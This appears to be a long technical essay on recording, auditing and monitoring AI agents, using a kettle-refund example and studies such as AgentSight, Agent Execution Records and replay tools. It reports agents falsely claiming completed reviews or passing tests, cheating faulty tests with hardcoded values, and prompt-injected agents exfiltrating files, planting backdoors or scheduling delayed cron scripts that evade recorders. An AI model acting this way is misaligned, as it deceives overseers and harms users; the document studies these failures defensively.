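"The agent used the 2024 policy" can mean three things. The policy was available if the agent could have opened it. The model was exposed to it if its text was in the input to a model call. It influenced the decision if, without it, the agent would have acted differently or would have been less likely to act as it did.

Logged permission settings and search results can establish availability. The stored input of each model call can establish exposure, and is better evidence of it than the tool call's result because the harness may shorten a long document before passing it to the model. In the kettle run, both policies were available, but the model received the text of the 2024 policy and only the title of the 2026 one.

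A log can show which data an agent read, but not whether the data influenced its decision, because that depends on what the agent would have done without it. Moreau and Missier illustrate this limit in the PROV standard with an artist who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint and produced a painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. A chain of use and generation is therefore necessary for derivation but not sufficient, and PROV does not specify how to determine whether derivation occurred.

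A complete log can rule out some explanations because every step in the chain is necessary. If the log shows that no model call received the detailed terms of the 2026 policy, those terms could not have affected the refund through this run's inputs. A log with gaps like Copilot's can't support that conclusion.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, uses the same distinction in its categories. Software can log that a step used a document, but whether the step depended on it must always be inferred, for example by rerunning the step without the document. A citation written by the agent is even weaker evidence of dependence, since a model can cite a passage it didn't use or act on a stored memory it never mentions. The survey also separates influence from support, because a false document can cause an action without justifying it.

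Reviewers who read a trace to judge which text mattered could easily be wrong, because few would guess the effects that Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) report in *Reading Too Much into Context*. They gave eight models 24 workplace decisions, each with a more cautious and a less cautious option. With no extra text, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option about 50% of the time. After reading an account of problems such as defects or delays, it chose that option about 0.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the less cautious option 41% of the time with no extra text, 1% after accounts of problems, and 83% after accounts of things going well.

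Reports of trouble are arguably a fair reason for caution, so the product test is clearer evidence. Five open-weight models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, so there was only one right answer. Reviews of packaging, appearance and other irrelevant features more than doubled the probability of a wrong choice. Praise for the wrong product raised the probability that a model would choose it by 19 percentage points, and criticism raised that probability by 17. Someone who found the critical review in a trace would probably have concluded that it counted against the product.

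Zheng and colleagues could measure these effects because they ran each task with and without the text. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies the same idea to individual agent runs. Shah's software restores the exact state before a chosen step, changes something, such as a tool's result, and reruns the agent from there many times, because a model can respond differently to identical input.

An engineer could rerun the kettle case 50 times with the 2024 policy text and 50 times with the 2026 text. If the agent granted the refund in 46 of the first set and 4 of the second, the outdated policy made a large difference, and removing it from the search index should prevent most such errors. If the agent granted the refund in 45 of the second set instead of 4, it probably grants refunds regardless of the policy, and removing the old document would fix very little.

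This test has limits too. It needs simulated tools, because with real ones the shop would issue up to 100 refunds. Shah checked the method on small artificial systems with known causes, which is weaker evidence than success on real failures. The result describes how the agent tends to behave in that situation, but the original run could have been an exception.

Asking a model to find the cause from the trace costs less than a rerun. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) uses a model to choose the source of an action from a list of candidates, and states that this doesn't identify a cause inside the acting model. Shah cites a 2025 benchmark in which models were asked to name the step responsible for a failure, and the best accuracy was about 14%. Newer models may do better, but their answers would still be inferred records. A rerun gives stronger evidence, but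 it requires the full input to the model call, which a team that kept only document identifiers might not be able to reassemble.

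## Recording why an agent acted

The only clue in the kettle trace to why the agent opened the wrong policy is a sentence in an output message, "The first result covers this." A reviewer who opens that trace will find it, but a shop with 10,000 refunds can't easily search for every run in which the agent took the top result without checking its date.

In March 2026, Vispute and Kadam proposed the Agent Execution Record (AER), a format in which an agent records its reasons for acting in dedicated fields as it works. They designed it mainly to answer questions that span many runs, such as how often agents change their plans or whether two agents draw the same conclusion from the same evidence.

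### DBINFRA-1458, a database failure

An AER covers one investigation. Its envelope, which applies to the whole run, includes an identifier and a delegation chain, which records whose authority the agent acted under. The record also stores each version of the agent's plan, with the reason for any change. Every step has an intent (why the agent chose the action), an observation (what it saw in the result) and an inference (what it concluded). The record ends with a verdict and its confidence score, the steps that support the verdict and the explanations the agent rejected.

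The running example, DBINFRA-1458, is an investigation of a database failure. The agent first tried to rule out DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. DNS was healthy, so it wrote "DNS ruled out. Check listeners." At step 2 the agent found that the listener, the process that accepts connections to the database, was down, and wrote "Proximate cause. Re-planning." This explained why nobody could connect, but the agent still had to find out why the listener had died. By step 4 it had concluded, with a confidence of 0.95, that the operating system had killed a process because the machine ran out of memory.

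An ordinary trace would also record these steps in order. The AER also keeps both plans and the reason for the change, so an engineer can search for investigations in which an agent found a proximate cause and kept looking. An agent that only restarts the listener could face the same failure the next night.

The evidence for the verdict leaves out step 1, which Vispute and Kadam treat as exploratory. Ruling out DNS still makes the verdict more credible, and this kind of work can be recorded in the list of rejected explanations, where each entry points to the step that counted against that explanation.

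Both lists are the agent's own account of what mattered. Wang, Zhang and colleagues classify such links as "declared" and consider them the weakest kind of provenance, so step 1 may have had an influence even though the agent omitted it.

Here are the main parts of an AER for the kettle refund, with invented entries.

| Part | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation chain | Head of customer service → support system → agent_17 | Harness |
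| Plan, version 1 | Find the delivery date, check the policy, decide | Model |
| Step 3, intent | "Read the current refund policy." | Model |
| Step 3, observation | "Refunds are allowed for 60 days." | Model |
| Step 3, inference | "41 days is inside the window." | Model |
| Verdict | Eligible, confidence 0.95 | Model |
| Evidence | Steps 1 and 3 | Model |
| Rejected alternatives | None | Model |

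The agent said it intended to read the current policy, but the harness recorded that it opened the 2024 version. If both facts are in fixed fields, a program can look for the same mismatch in every refund. The empty list of alternatives is also a clue, because the search had returned two policies. Few reviewers would notice that omission in free text, but anyone can search for an empty field. However, a model told to fill in the field may invent an alternative it never considered.

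The delegation chain partly fills the authorisation gap that TinyFish found in the OpenTelemetry fields. For the kettle refund, the shop would also need to record the limit on the delegated authority, such as refunds of up to $50 without approval. The harness should write these entries from login and permission settings, since a model could supply any name. The chain may itself be sensitive, so Vispute and Kadam let the company's access rules determine who can see it.

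### Rebuilding the reasons later

Many agent frameworks already save a copy of the agent's state, called a checkpoint, after each step so that a crashed run can resume. Vispute and Kadam argue that an agent's reasons cannot, in general, be reliably reconstructed from these checkpoints.

One argument for recording why an agent acted is that two runs can make the same tool call for different reasons. One support agent might open the 2024 policy because it came first in the search results. Another might open it on the assumption that older orders fall under older rules. The tool call and its result would be identical, but the first agent needs a better search index and the second needs an instruction about which policy applies.

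This argument is convincing when the saved state contains only actions and results, but weaker when it also contains everything the model wrote. With full content capture, the kettle trace already includes "The first result covers this", so nobody has to reconstruct the agent's reason. For a team that stores every message, the case for an AER depends more on Vispute and Kadam's other point, that text extracted afterwards varies in form.

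*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Yufeng Wang, 2026) partly tests that point. Models played Texas Hold'em and wrote each decision on a line labelled DECISION before acting. Wang then compared the stated decisions with the actions, using two methods to find what each model had stated.

| How Wang found the decision | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled line: decision differs from action | 0.7% | 1.8% |
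| Labelled line: decision found | 95% of responses | 100% |
| Phrase search: decision differs from action | 26.4% | 22.0% |
| Phrase search: decision found | 51% of responses | 76% |

The phrase search looked for wording such as "should raise" and took the last match. Models often mention several moves before choosing one, so the search frequently picked the wrong move. An investigator who relied on this search would have concluded that the agents ignored their own decisions about a quarter of the time, when in fact they almost always followed them.

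Another language model reading the same text would probably make fewer mistakes than a phrase search, so the table overstates what a careful team would lose by extracting decisions later. But a reason is harder to identify than a poker move, which comes from a list of four options.

Asking for a label can also fail. DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its reasoning in a separate field, and the phrase search found a conclusion in fewer than 1% of its answers. The labelled line did better, but it appeared in only 62% of responses.

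Labels also let agents word the same reason differently each time. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models on 19 tasks, ten times each. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. Their final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the tool sequences were the same. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the messages were answers to users, but there is little reason to expect stated reasons to be more uniform.

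The AER has this problem too. Its intent field fixes where a reason goes, but differently worded entries, such as "Read the current refund policy" and "Check the returns rules", could mean the same thing. To count reasons across thousands of runs, a team needs a fixed list of categories. The AER allows for this through domain profiles, which add vocabulary for a particular kind of work. For example, the profile for failure investigations has a taxonomy of root causes, and the security profile uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

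### Asking before the action

Asking a model for its reason before it acts is useful mainly because the written reason becomes part of the model's input and can affect what it does next. Forgetting is less of a concern than it is with people. If someone gives the model the same stored input a month later, it will write a new explanation much as it would have a second after acting.

There is some evidence of such an effect. In *Think-Augmented Function Calling*, Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) added a "think" field to each tool, where the model explains its choice before writing the tool's arguments. The software removes the explanation before running the tool. On ToolBench, a set of tasks that use real web services, average pass rates rose by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points, for instance from 57.5% to 59.2% for GPT-4o.

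This result gives modest support to Vispute and Kadam's remark that asking for structured reasons often improves an agent's responses. Some of the gain may come from the instructions for the reason field, which Wei and colleagues refined over five rounds without testing whether the explanations were true. A team that adds a reason field should test the agent again, because the field may change what the agent does.

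PostHog, which makes analytics software, already lets companies that run MCP tools record agents' stated reasons for calling them. PostHog's *Capturing agent intent* describes how its software adds a `context` argument to each tool, with instructions for the agent to explain in 15 to 25 words why it is calling the tool. One example is "Retrieving a customer's recent pageviews to triage a drop in conversion". The explanation goes to the tool's owner, who may have no other access to the agent's reasoning.

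An agent can omit the argument without causing an error. If it does, the tool's owner can use code to guess the intent, perhaps from the tool's name, and PostHog labels the result "inferred" to distinguish it from the agent's own words. The reasons can also contain personal data, so PostHog tells agents to write "the customer" instead of a name. It also removes details such as email addresses and card numbers if an agent includes them anyway.

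### AgentTrace and reasoning taken from output

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) proposes a system that records whatever reasoning the model already writes, which suits teams that don't want to change their agent's prompts or tools. Operational records cover the methods the agent's program runs, including their start, end and any errors. Cognitive records cover prompts, responses, written reasoning and confidence estimates. Contextual records cover contact with outside systems such as databases and web services. All three kinds of record share a trace id and the same set of identifying fields.

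AgentTrace wraps the agent's methods while the program is running. When the model responds, the wrapper looks for reasoning between known markers, inside XML tags or in named fields such as "plan" and "reflection". If it finds separate reasoning, it logs that as a cognitive record and passes on the rest of the response. Otherwise, it passes the response on unchanged. The only clue to why the kettle agent acted, "The first result covers this", has no marker around it, so it would probably remain only in the raw response.

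| | Agent Execution Record | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the reasons | The agent fills in fields at each step | Software finds them in the model's output |
| Work for the developer | New prompts, and code in the agent's loop | A wrapper around the existing agent |
| Form | The same fields at every step | Whatever form the model used |
| Main risk | The agent writes a reason to satisfy the form | The software finds no reason, or only part of one |

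AgentTrace is much easier to add to an existing agent. It also keeps text that the model wrote while working on the task, which may be more candid than an entry written for an auditor. The AER is better for comparing runs, because it records an answer to the same question at every step. It also works when the model's provider doesn't expose the written reasoning.

Some of AgentTrace's design choices suit debugging better than auditing. Its operational records contain only summaries, such as the number of arguments and the type of result, which would not show that the agent opened the 2024 policy. A logging failure never stops the agent, which is sensible for a service that must stay available, but it means a refund could go through without a record. Removing the reasoning from an answer could also affect an agent whose harness normally feeds that text into the next model call.

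### Checking self-reported reasons

Neither paper reports a full evaluation. AlSayyad and colleagues describe AgentTrace's overhead as low but give no measurements. Vispute and Kadam report a preliminary deployment on an agent that investigates the causes of failures, but their other tests are still planned. They chose ten questions about groups of agents and predict that AERs will answer all of them, and that existing records could not practically answer six to eight of them.

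Vispute and Kadam accept that an agent's account of itself may not be trustworthy. The quality of the entries depends on how well the prompt asks for them, and an agent may state one intent and do something else. To check for these problems, they plan to have experts rate the stated intent of 50 randomly chosen steps, and to test whether agents that report ruling out DNS had actually run a DNS check. They also plan to test calibration by checking whether experts agree more often with verdicts that have higher confidence scores. Their design also compares the agent's reports with independently captured calls.

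They also reply that medicine and law rely on case notes, which are self-reported too. The comparison is fair up to a point. A doctor's note is useful partly because a hospital can compare it with test results and prescriptions, and can question the doctor. An AER needs similar support from observed records. If the stated intent is the only evidence of what the agent was trying to do, the comparison doesn't do much to justify trusting it.

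Agents often report work as complete with no logged check to support the claim. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 real sessions with coding agents. After editing code, the agents marked 322 items on their to-do lists as complete. In 186 of those cases (57.8%), the logs contained no test or other check between the edit and the "completed" status. The work may still have been correct, and the software that looked for checks may have missed some. But the developer couldn't tell from the status alone whether the work was finished.

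Khan and K S treat such a status as a claim until independent evidence supports it. *ExecWeave* (2026) similarly warns against treating "reported by the agent" and "observed by the machine" as the same category of truth. The source column in the kettle AER separates the two.

Separate fields also make it possible to check whether an agent's decision follows from its stated reasoning. In another part of the poker study, Wang required four labelled lines: the estimated chance of winning, the chance needed to justify a call, the rule for choosing a move, and the decision. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning and needed 16.7% to justify a call. Its rule was to raise if the difference was more than five percentage points, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

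About a third of Haiku's wrong decisions that Wang could analyse had this fault, and in nearly all of these the agent was more cautious than its own rule. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically reduced the fault from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. A program could find these cases, without anyone having to read each one, because the inputs, rule and decision were in separate fields rather than a single "reason" field.

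The kettle refund would pass the same check, because a refund at 41 days is consistent with a 60-day limit. Only the observed record shows that the limit came from the wrong policy. Even a record that passes both checks may leave out what drove the decision, a problem studied in experiments on faithfulness.

### Mock replay

Recorded runs can also serve as tests for a new model. Vispute and Kadam describe a method they call mock replay, in which a new model or prompt works through an old investigation using the recorded tool results instead of contacting live systems. The software then compares the new observations, inferences and verdict with the originals. Their example for DBINFRA-1458 is a hypothetical upgrade from a model called codex-5.3 to codex-6.0.

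| Step | Original model | New model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "DNS ruled out. Check listeners." | "DNS healthy. Listeners next." | Equivalent |
| 2 | "Proximate cause. Re-planning." | "Listener down. Check CRS." | New model doesn't revise its plan |
| 4 | Killed for lack of memory, 0.95 | Killed for lack of memory, 0.91 | Same verdict |

Their summary lists three of the four steps as matching. The wording differs at step 1, so a person or another model has to judge that the two entries are equivalent, which makes the match itself an inferred record. The difference at step 2 could also be chance, so a team should also replay the old model several times to learn how much variation is normal.

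Replay is harder when the new model makes a call that the original never made. If a better model opened the 2026 refund policy, the kettle run would have no recorded result for that call, so the replay would fail at the point where the new model improved on the old one.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI worked on this problem with about 120,000 internal runs of the company's coding agent, Codex. They used another model to imitate the tools. If a call was identical to a recorded one, the model could return the recorded result. For other calls, it could draw on a copy of the code from the time of the run, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

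A separate model was then shown a real and a simulated continuation of each run and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. This is encouraging, but a realistic result may still be wrong. A simulated refund policy with a 45-day limit would look ordinary but invalidate the test. For the kettle case, the shop would do better to supply the real 2026 policy from its document system.

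Replay can also test ordinary code. If the shop adds a date check to its refund tool, replay can show whether the check would have stopped the kettle refund. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets a developer choose which steps come from the record and which run again. The shop would take the model's original refund request from the record and send it to the new tool in a test environment. If every step came from the record, the new tool would never run, and the old refund would appear whether or not the check worked.

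Chawla and Koul tried this on six small incidents they built, including one in which the agent confused a refund amount with the order number. They made 192 small changes to the corrected tools. Tests that ran the tools again caught 51 of the changes, including every one that let the original harmful action through. Tests that took every step from the record caught none. The models in these incidents were simulated, so the results provide little evidence of how reliably the method works with a live agent.

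Chronicle raises an error if a recorded step occurs more or fewer times in the new run than in the old one, but not if the steps occur the same number of times in a different order. In the medical scheduling example, the agent's only mistake was cancelling one appointment before securing another.

Mock replay also increases the amount a team has to store, because it needs the full tool results. Vispute and Kadam estimate that an AER for a ten-step investigation takes 25 to 130 kilobytes, compared with about 560 for a series of checkpoints. They describe these figures as stylised estimates, not measurements. A record at the small end of the range may well lack the raw results needed for replay, since storing them is optional. By default, their software limits storage to 50 records and 14 days, so a team has to mark the cases it wants to keep before it knows which model it will test them on.

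## Recording an agent from outside

When an agent runs a script, the harness can record the exact command and the text the script printed, but not what else the script did while it ran. The script might have opened a password file, started a second program and sent data to an outside server, and the trace could still show only a successful tool call.

The operating system handles all of those actions and can log them, but it has no record of what the user asked for or what the model wrote. In *AgentSight* (2025), Zheng, Yu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to tidy up some code. While looking up documentation, the agent reads malicious instructions on a web page and adds a backdoor, a hidden way into the software. The application's trace shows a successful "execute script" call and the system log shows a command-line program writing to a file, but a legitimate edit could have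 produced the same two entries.

A log made outside the agent is also harder for the agent to alter. An agent that can edit files may be able to edit its own logs. The Hugging Face incident, covered later, involved falsified records.

### How AgentSight works

AgentSight relies on eBPF, a feature of the Linux kernel, which is the part of the operating system that controls files, running programs and network connections. Programs use these by sending the kernel requests, known as system calls. With eBPF, an administrator can attach a small program to a chosen point in the kernel or in another program without changing the agent's code. The small program runs whenever execution reaches that point. According to the *eBPF Documentation*, before running the small program, Linux checks that it will finish and cannot crash the system.

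AgentSight records two streams this way. One is the agent's conversation with the model. The messages are encrypted in transit, so a recorder on the network would capture only unreadable data. AgentSight instead attaches probes to two functions the agent's software uses, copying outgoing messages before `SSL_write` encrypts them and replies after `SSL_read` decrypts them.

The other stream consists of kernel events, such as starting a program, opening a file or connecting to a network address. A busy machine produces a huge number of these, so AgentSight tracks the agent's process (running program) and its descendants, and discards events from all other processes.

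It then uses three signals to link events to the model's responses:

- process lineage, meaning that the agent or one of its descendants caused the event
- temporal proximity, meaning that the event came soon after a response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds
- argument matching, meaning that a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the event

In this invented example, the model's response asks the harness to run `python fix_dates.py`.

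| Time after response | Kernel event | In the agent's process tree | Within 500 ms | Named in the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | Started `python fix_dates.py` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 310 ms | Opened `passwords.txt` | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2,400 ms | Connected to an outside server | Yes | No | No |

AgentSight would keep all three events because they come from the agent's process tree. The first event clearly belongs to this response, but only lineage links the connection to the agent. If another response had arrived in the meantime, lineage would not show which of the two responses had led to the connection.

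Zheng and colleagues write that the signals "definitively establish causal relationships", but they also call the method "heuristic linking", which seems more accurate. The system observes kernel events but infers the links between them and the model's responses. The final assessment is also inferred, by a second model that reads the linked trace as a security analyst would and includes a confidence score.

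Recording from outside also bypasses the harness's content settings. In the kettle run, AgentSight could have captured the text of the 2024 policy as it was sent to the model, even with content capture off. That text would help an investigator, but capturing it creates the privacy problem that the OpenTelemetry default is meant to avoid. eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, the documentation for a later version, warns users to treat the captured data as sensitive because it can include prompts, responses and file paths.

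### Overhead and case studies

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. Bao, Liu and colleagues later repeated the comparison in *AgentLoupe* (2026), with similar tasks, a newer version of Claude Code and five runs of each.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Added time | Added time, Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
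| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Both sets of results average 2.9%. The figures for single tasks are less reliable because there were only a few runs, and an agent may take a different number of steps in each. The AgentSight paper doesn't give the cost of the second model's analysis, which could matter more to a company than a 3% delay.

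In the first of the paper's three case studies, an agent had to download and build a program. The project's README directed it to a web page, where a hidden prompt made the agent read `/etc/passwd`, a list of user accounts, and send it to an outside server, with the command disguised as a build step. AgentSight captured the attack from the first page request to the transfer and merged 521 events into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score and concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

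In the second case, a research agent kept calling a web search tool with the same wrong arguments and getting an error. AgentSight detected the unusual resource use, and the second model identified the loop. An ordinary trace would probably have revealed the loop too, because every failed call passes through the harness.

In the third case, six coding agents worked on the same repository, and the linked trace contained 3,153 events. The agent building the user interface and the agent testing it sometimes blocked each other because both needed the same locked files. This is a better argument for system-level recording, since the conflict arose between processes and might not appear in either agent's own trace. The paper suggests that clearer roles would save time and money but does not test this.

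All three cases are demonstrations. The paper does not report how many attacks AgentSight would miss or how often the second model would raise a false alarm. A company that runs thousands of builds a day would need to know the false-alarm rate before letting the system block anything.

The technique has since spread beyond research. OpenTelemetry now has a stable eBPF tool that captures MCP messages and calls to several model providers without changes to the application. It runs only on Linux and needs administrator rights or equivalent privileges. AgentSight's eBPF recording has similar requirements. It does not work on the code editor Cursor, so AgentSight reads Cursor's session files instead.

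### Comparing the agent's report with its calls

Outside records can also be used to check an agent's account of its own work, which is often wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files, and used the logged tool results to work out which files each model had seen. A file counted as seen if just one line unique to it reached the model. Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

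Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found similar claims in real coding sessions. One agent reported "All tests pass" when the log contained no test run. They also used a model to judge whether the logs supported the agents' claims, but it was too lenient. In a sample of 99 claims, it accepted 67%, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. This is a good reason to use ordinary code, where possible, to compare fixed fields.

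Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a comparison of this kind for the Agent Execution Record, in which the agent itself reports its tool calls. Three interceptors collect independent evidence:

- A wrapper around each local MCP server logs every request and response.
- A hook in Bash, the program that runs shell commands, logs each command and its arguments before it runs.
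- A background process logs when files in the agent's working directories appear, change or disappear.

The agent can read these logs but not modify them. After the session, a program called the reconciler compares them with the agent's record. It looks for calls that appear only in the logs or only in the record, and checks whether the tool names and inputs match.

In the paper's example, an agent reported searching the Montreal region, but its tool call named Ashburn. This kind of mistake could lead to a wrong diagnosis, because an empty result from Ashburn is no evidence that Montreal is free of faults. The wrapper's log would contain the request as sent, so a simple text comparison with the agent's report could find the error. A harness with content capture turned on would also have recorded "Ashburn". The interceptors add more when the only other record of the calls is a list the agent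 wrote itself.

In an invented session, the agent reports 20 calls and the interceptors log 21 (14 MCP calls and 7 shell commands). The reconciler matches 18 reported calls with logged ones. Two reported calls have no match in the log, and the agent didn't report three of the logged calls (one MCP call and two shell commands). Of the 18 matched pairs, one has different tool names and another has the same tool but different regions.

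| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MCP coverage | 13 of 14 logged MCP calls reported | 92.9% |
| Shell coverage | 5 of 7 logged commands reported | 71.4% |
| Overall coverage | 18 of 21 logged calls reported | 85.7% |
| Tool match rate | 17 of 18 pairs | 94.4% |
| Input match rate | 16 of the 17 pairs with the same tool | 94.1% |
| Fabrication rate | 2 of 20 reported calls unmatched | 10.0% |
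| Hidden call rate | 3 of 21 logged calls unreported | 14.3% |

Five calls are unmatched and two pairs are mismatched. Someone who compared only the totals, 20 and 21, would have expected one missing entry.

The reconciler also produces a fidelity score between 0 and 1. Vispute and Kadam list its components as MCP coverage, shell coverage, tool match rate, fabrication rate and hidden call rate. They don't define the rates exactly, so the denominators in the table are one reasonable choice. They also don't say how to weight the components, so nobody can calculate a single score for this session from the paper.

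The list of components appears to have two problems. Under the table's definitions, a hidden call counts twice, because it raises the hidden call rate and lowers coverage. The list also omits input match, the check that catches the Montreal error, so a record with that error could have a perfect score unless the tool match rate includes inputs.

A call can go unmatched even when the agent's report is honest. The Bash hook logs each command separately, so a single reported call such as `cd shop && make test` produces two entries. A call that seems fabricated may have gone to a remote MCP server, where the wrapper did not record it. The Model Context Protocol has two standard ways of carrying messages, and the wrapper covers the one for local servers but not the one that uses HTTP.

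The harness can also cause fabricated results. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) found that agents built on 13 mostly older models reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of traces, depending on the model. This happened largely because models wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same response, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call, so changing the harness would prevent many such cases.

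A reviewer should look at the unmatched calls before relying on a score, because a hidden command that lists a folder would lower the score as much as one that deletes a database.

The interceptors also have gaps. The file watcher records changes but not reads, so it would not show an agent opening the 2024 refund policy. Bash normally lets a script remove hooks like the one used here, although Vispute and Kadam state that the agent cannot disable it. A Python program can also start other programs without using Bash. Kernel events would be a safer source for this part of the check.

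### Delayed actions and remote services

AgentSight can lose track of an action that an agent schedules for later. In an attack that Bao and colleagues tested, the agent writes a malicious script and adds it to cron, the Linux scheduler, to run every hour. The agent may have exited long before cron starts the script. The new process is not a descendant of the agent, and the delay is far longer than 500 milliseconds, so AgentSight neither keeps the event nor links it to the request.

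Their own system, AgentLoupe, labels each exchange with the model. The label passes to any process the agent starts, then to any file the process writes, and then to any process that later opens the file. In the cron test, AgentLoupe traced the script's network connection back to the exchange that produced the script. The system added 4.5% to 8.0% to the running time of the three tasks.

Labels can also spread too far. If an agent edits a shared settings file, every program that reads the file could inherit the label, even those that ignore the line the agent changed. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how many links are false or missing.

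*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar marks on files and processes but does not record the model's messages. In its test, an unrelated program read a file that an agent's script had written and renamed. An application trace missed the connection, while Agent-Warden reconstructed it in all 30 runs of each version on each of two machines. All the runs used the same prepared scenario, so they show that the result is repeatable but not how well the system would handle other cases. The marks on files can also disappear when the machine restarts or runs short of memory.

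Agent-Warden's design assumes the agent has not gained control of the kernel. The same condition applies to the other eBPF recorders, since an agent with full administrator rights could switch them off.

Local recording also can't show what happens on other machines. For the kettle refund, it could capture the request to the payment service and the reply, but not what the service did with the request. Some model providers run tools such as web search on their own servers, so those tools leave no local system calls to record. The shop would need the provider's logs to check what those tools did.

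Even a complete record of actions may not be enough to recognise cheating. In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) built a harness that runs a shell command only if the model first states the type of action and the reason for it. After each command, the harness checks whether the file changes fit the stated type. For instance, a command declared as read-only should leave every file unchanged.

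They tested it on programming tasks with faulty tests, which an agent could pass only by cheating. Two models cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs. The file changes contradicted the declared type in 3 of those runs, while the stated reasons revealed the cheating in 44, including those 3. One agent wrote that it was adding a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests".

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the outside check. Agents made most of their edits with file tools, for which the harness assigned the type itself, so there was no declaration to contradict. A rule flagging any change to the test files should catch the 16 runs where agents altered them. But in the other 33, the agent wrote code tailored to the faulty test, and the harness recorded only an ordinary edit to a file the agent was supposed to change. Detecting those cases requires reading the code or the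 agent's stated reason, and in five of the 49 cheating runs the stated reasons didn't reveal the cheating.

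## Using the record while the agent is running

A record can prevent harm only if software or a person reads it in time to act. *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it during operation and investigating incidents afterwards. An investigator can spend a week on one trace, but a monitor may have less than a second to decide, without knowing how the run will end.

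### Three meanings of "real time"

Companies use "real time" to describe three arrangements. A blocking check holds a tool call until a rule or a model approves it. The date comparison that could have stopped the kettle refund is one example. An alert reaches a person or a program seconds or minutes after a suspicious step, which is too late to prevent the $60 loss but may be in time for the next customer's request. A review soon after the run covers everything up to the final message and is mostly useful for correcting damage and finding similar cases.

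| | Blocking check | Alert | Review after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspicious action | Waits for a verdict | Has usually happened | Has happened |
| Delay for the agent | On every checked call | None | None |
| Evidence | The request and the run so far | Also the result and perhaps some later steps | The whole run |
| Suits | Payments, deletions, publishing data | Harm that grows over time | Mistakes that someone can undo |

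The choice between an alert and a blocking check should usually depend on whether the action can be reversed. In March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen's *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (2026). An alert after five minutes would have shortened the exposure, but only a blocking check could have prevented it. Late review does less harm with ordinary code changes. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) notes that a risk score can arrive after engineers have merged an agent's code. They can normally reverse the merge, unless the code has already done damage on a live system.

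Pausing every tool call for a check would slow the agent down. The kettle run took 7.2 seconds, so a one-second check on each of its four tool calls would lengthen it by 56%, while a check on the refund alone would add 14%. Checking every call would also cost more money. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an Anthropic finding that live classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe, can add over 20% to the cost of running a model.

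Claude Code has an "auto mode" that uses a classifier to check only some actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file searches skip the classifier because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder skip it too, because version control lets the user review them later. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions with outside effects before they run.

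### The fields a check needs before an action

The harness has the model's request before it runs the tool, so it can assemble everything a blocking check needs. For the kettle refund, with an invented spending limit, that would be:

| Field | Value before the refund |
|---|---|
| Tool | `issue_refund` |
| Arguments | Order 4417, $60 |
| Target and its current state | A kettle delivered 41 days ago |
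| Identity | agent_17, acting for the shop |
| Permission | Refunds within 30 days of delivery, up to $50 without approval |

A few lines of ordinary code could reject this request on two grounds without reading the model's reasoning. But the code would need the limits as data, and logging systems often leave them out.

Other fields exist only after the action: the payment service's response, any error, the time taken, changes in other systems and the customer's later complaint. The check can use results from earlier calls, which is where it gets the 41-day figure. A trace database usually can't supply any of this in time, because OpenTelemetry software normally sends a span after the step has ended.

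Whether an action should be allowed can depend on the state of its target. Sending code to a private team repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one may be a leak. Claude Code's classifier now receives data on whether the destination is public, private or trusted, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it also receives the repository's current state, so it can identify what the command would destroy.

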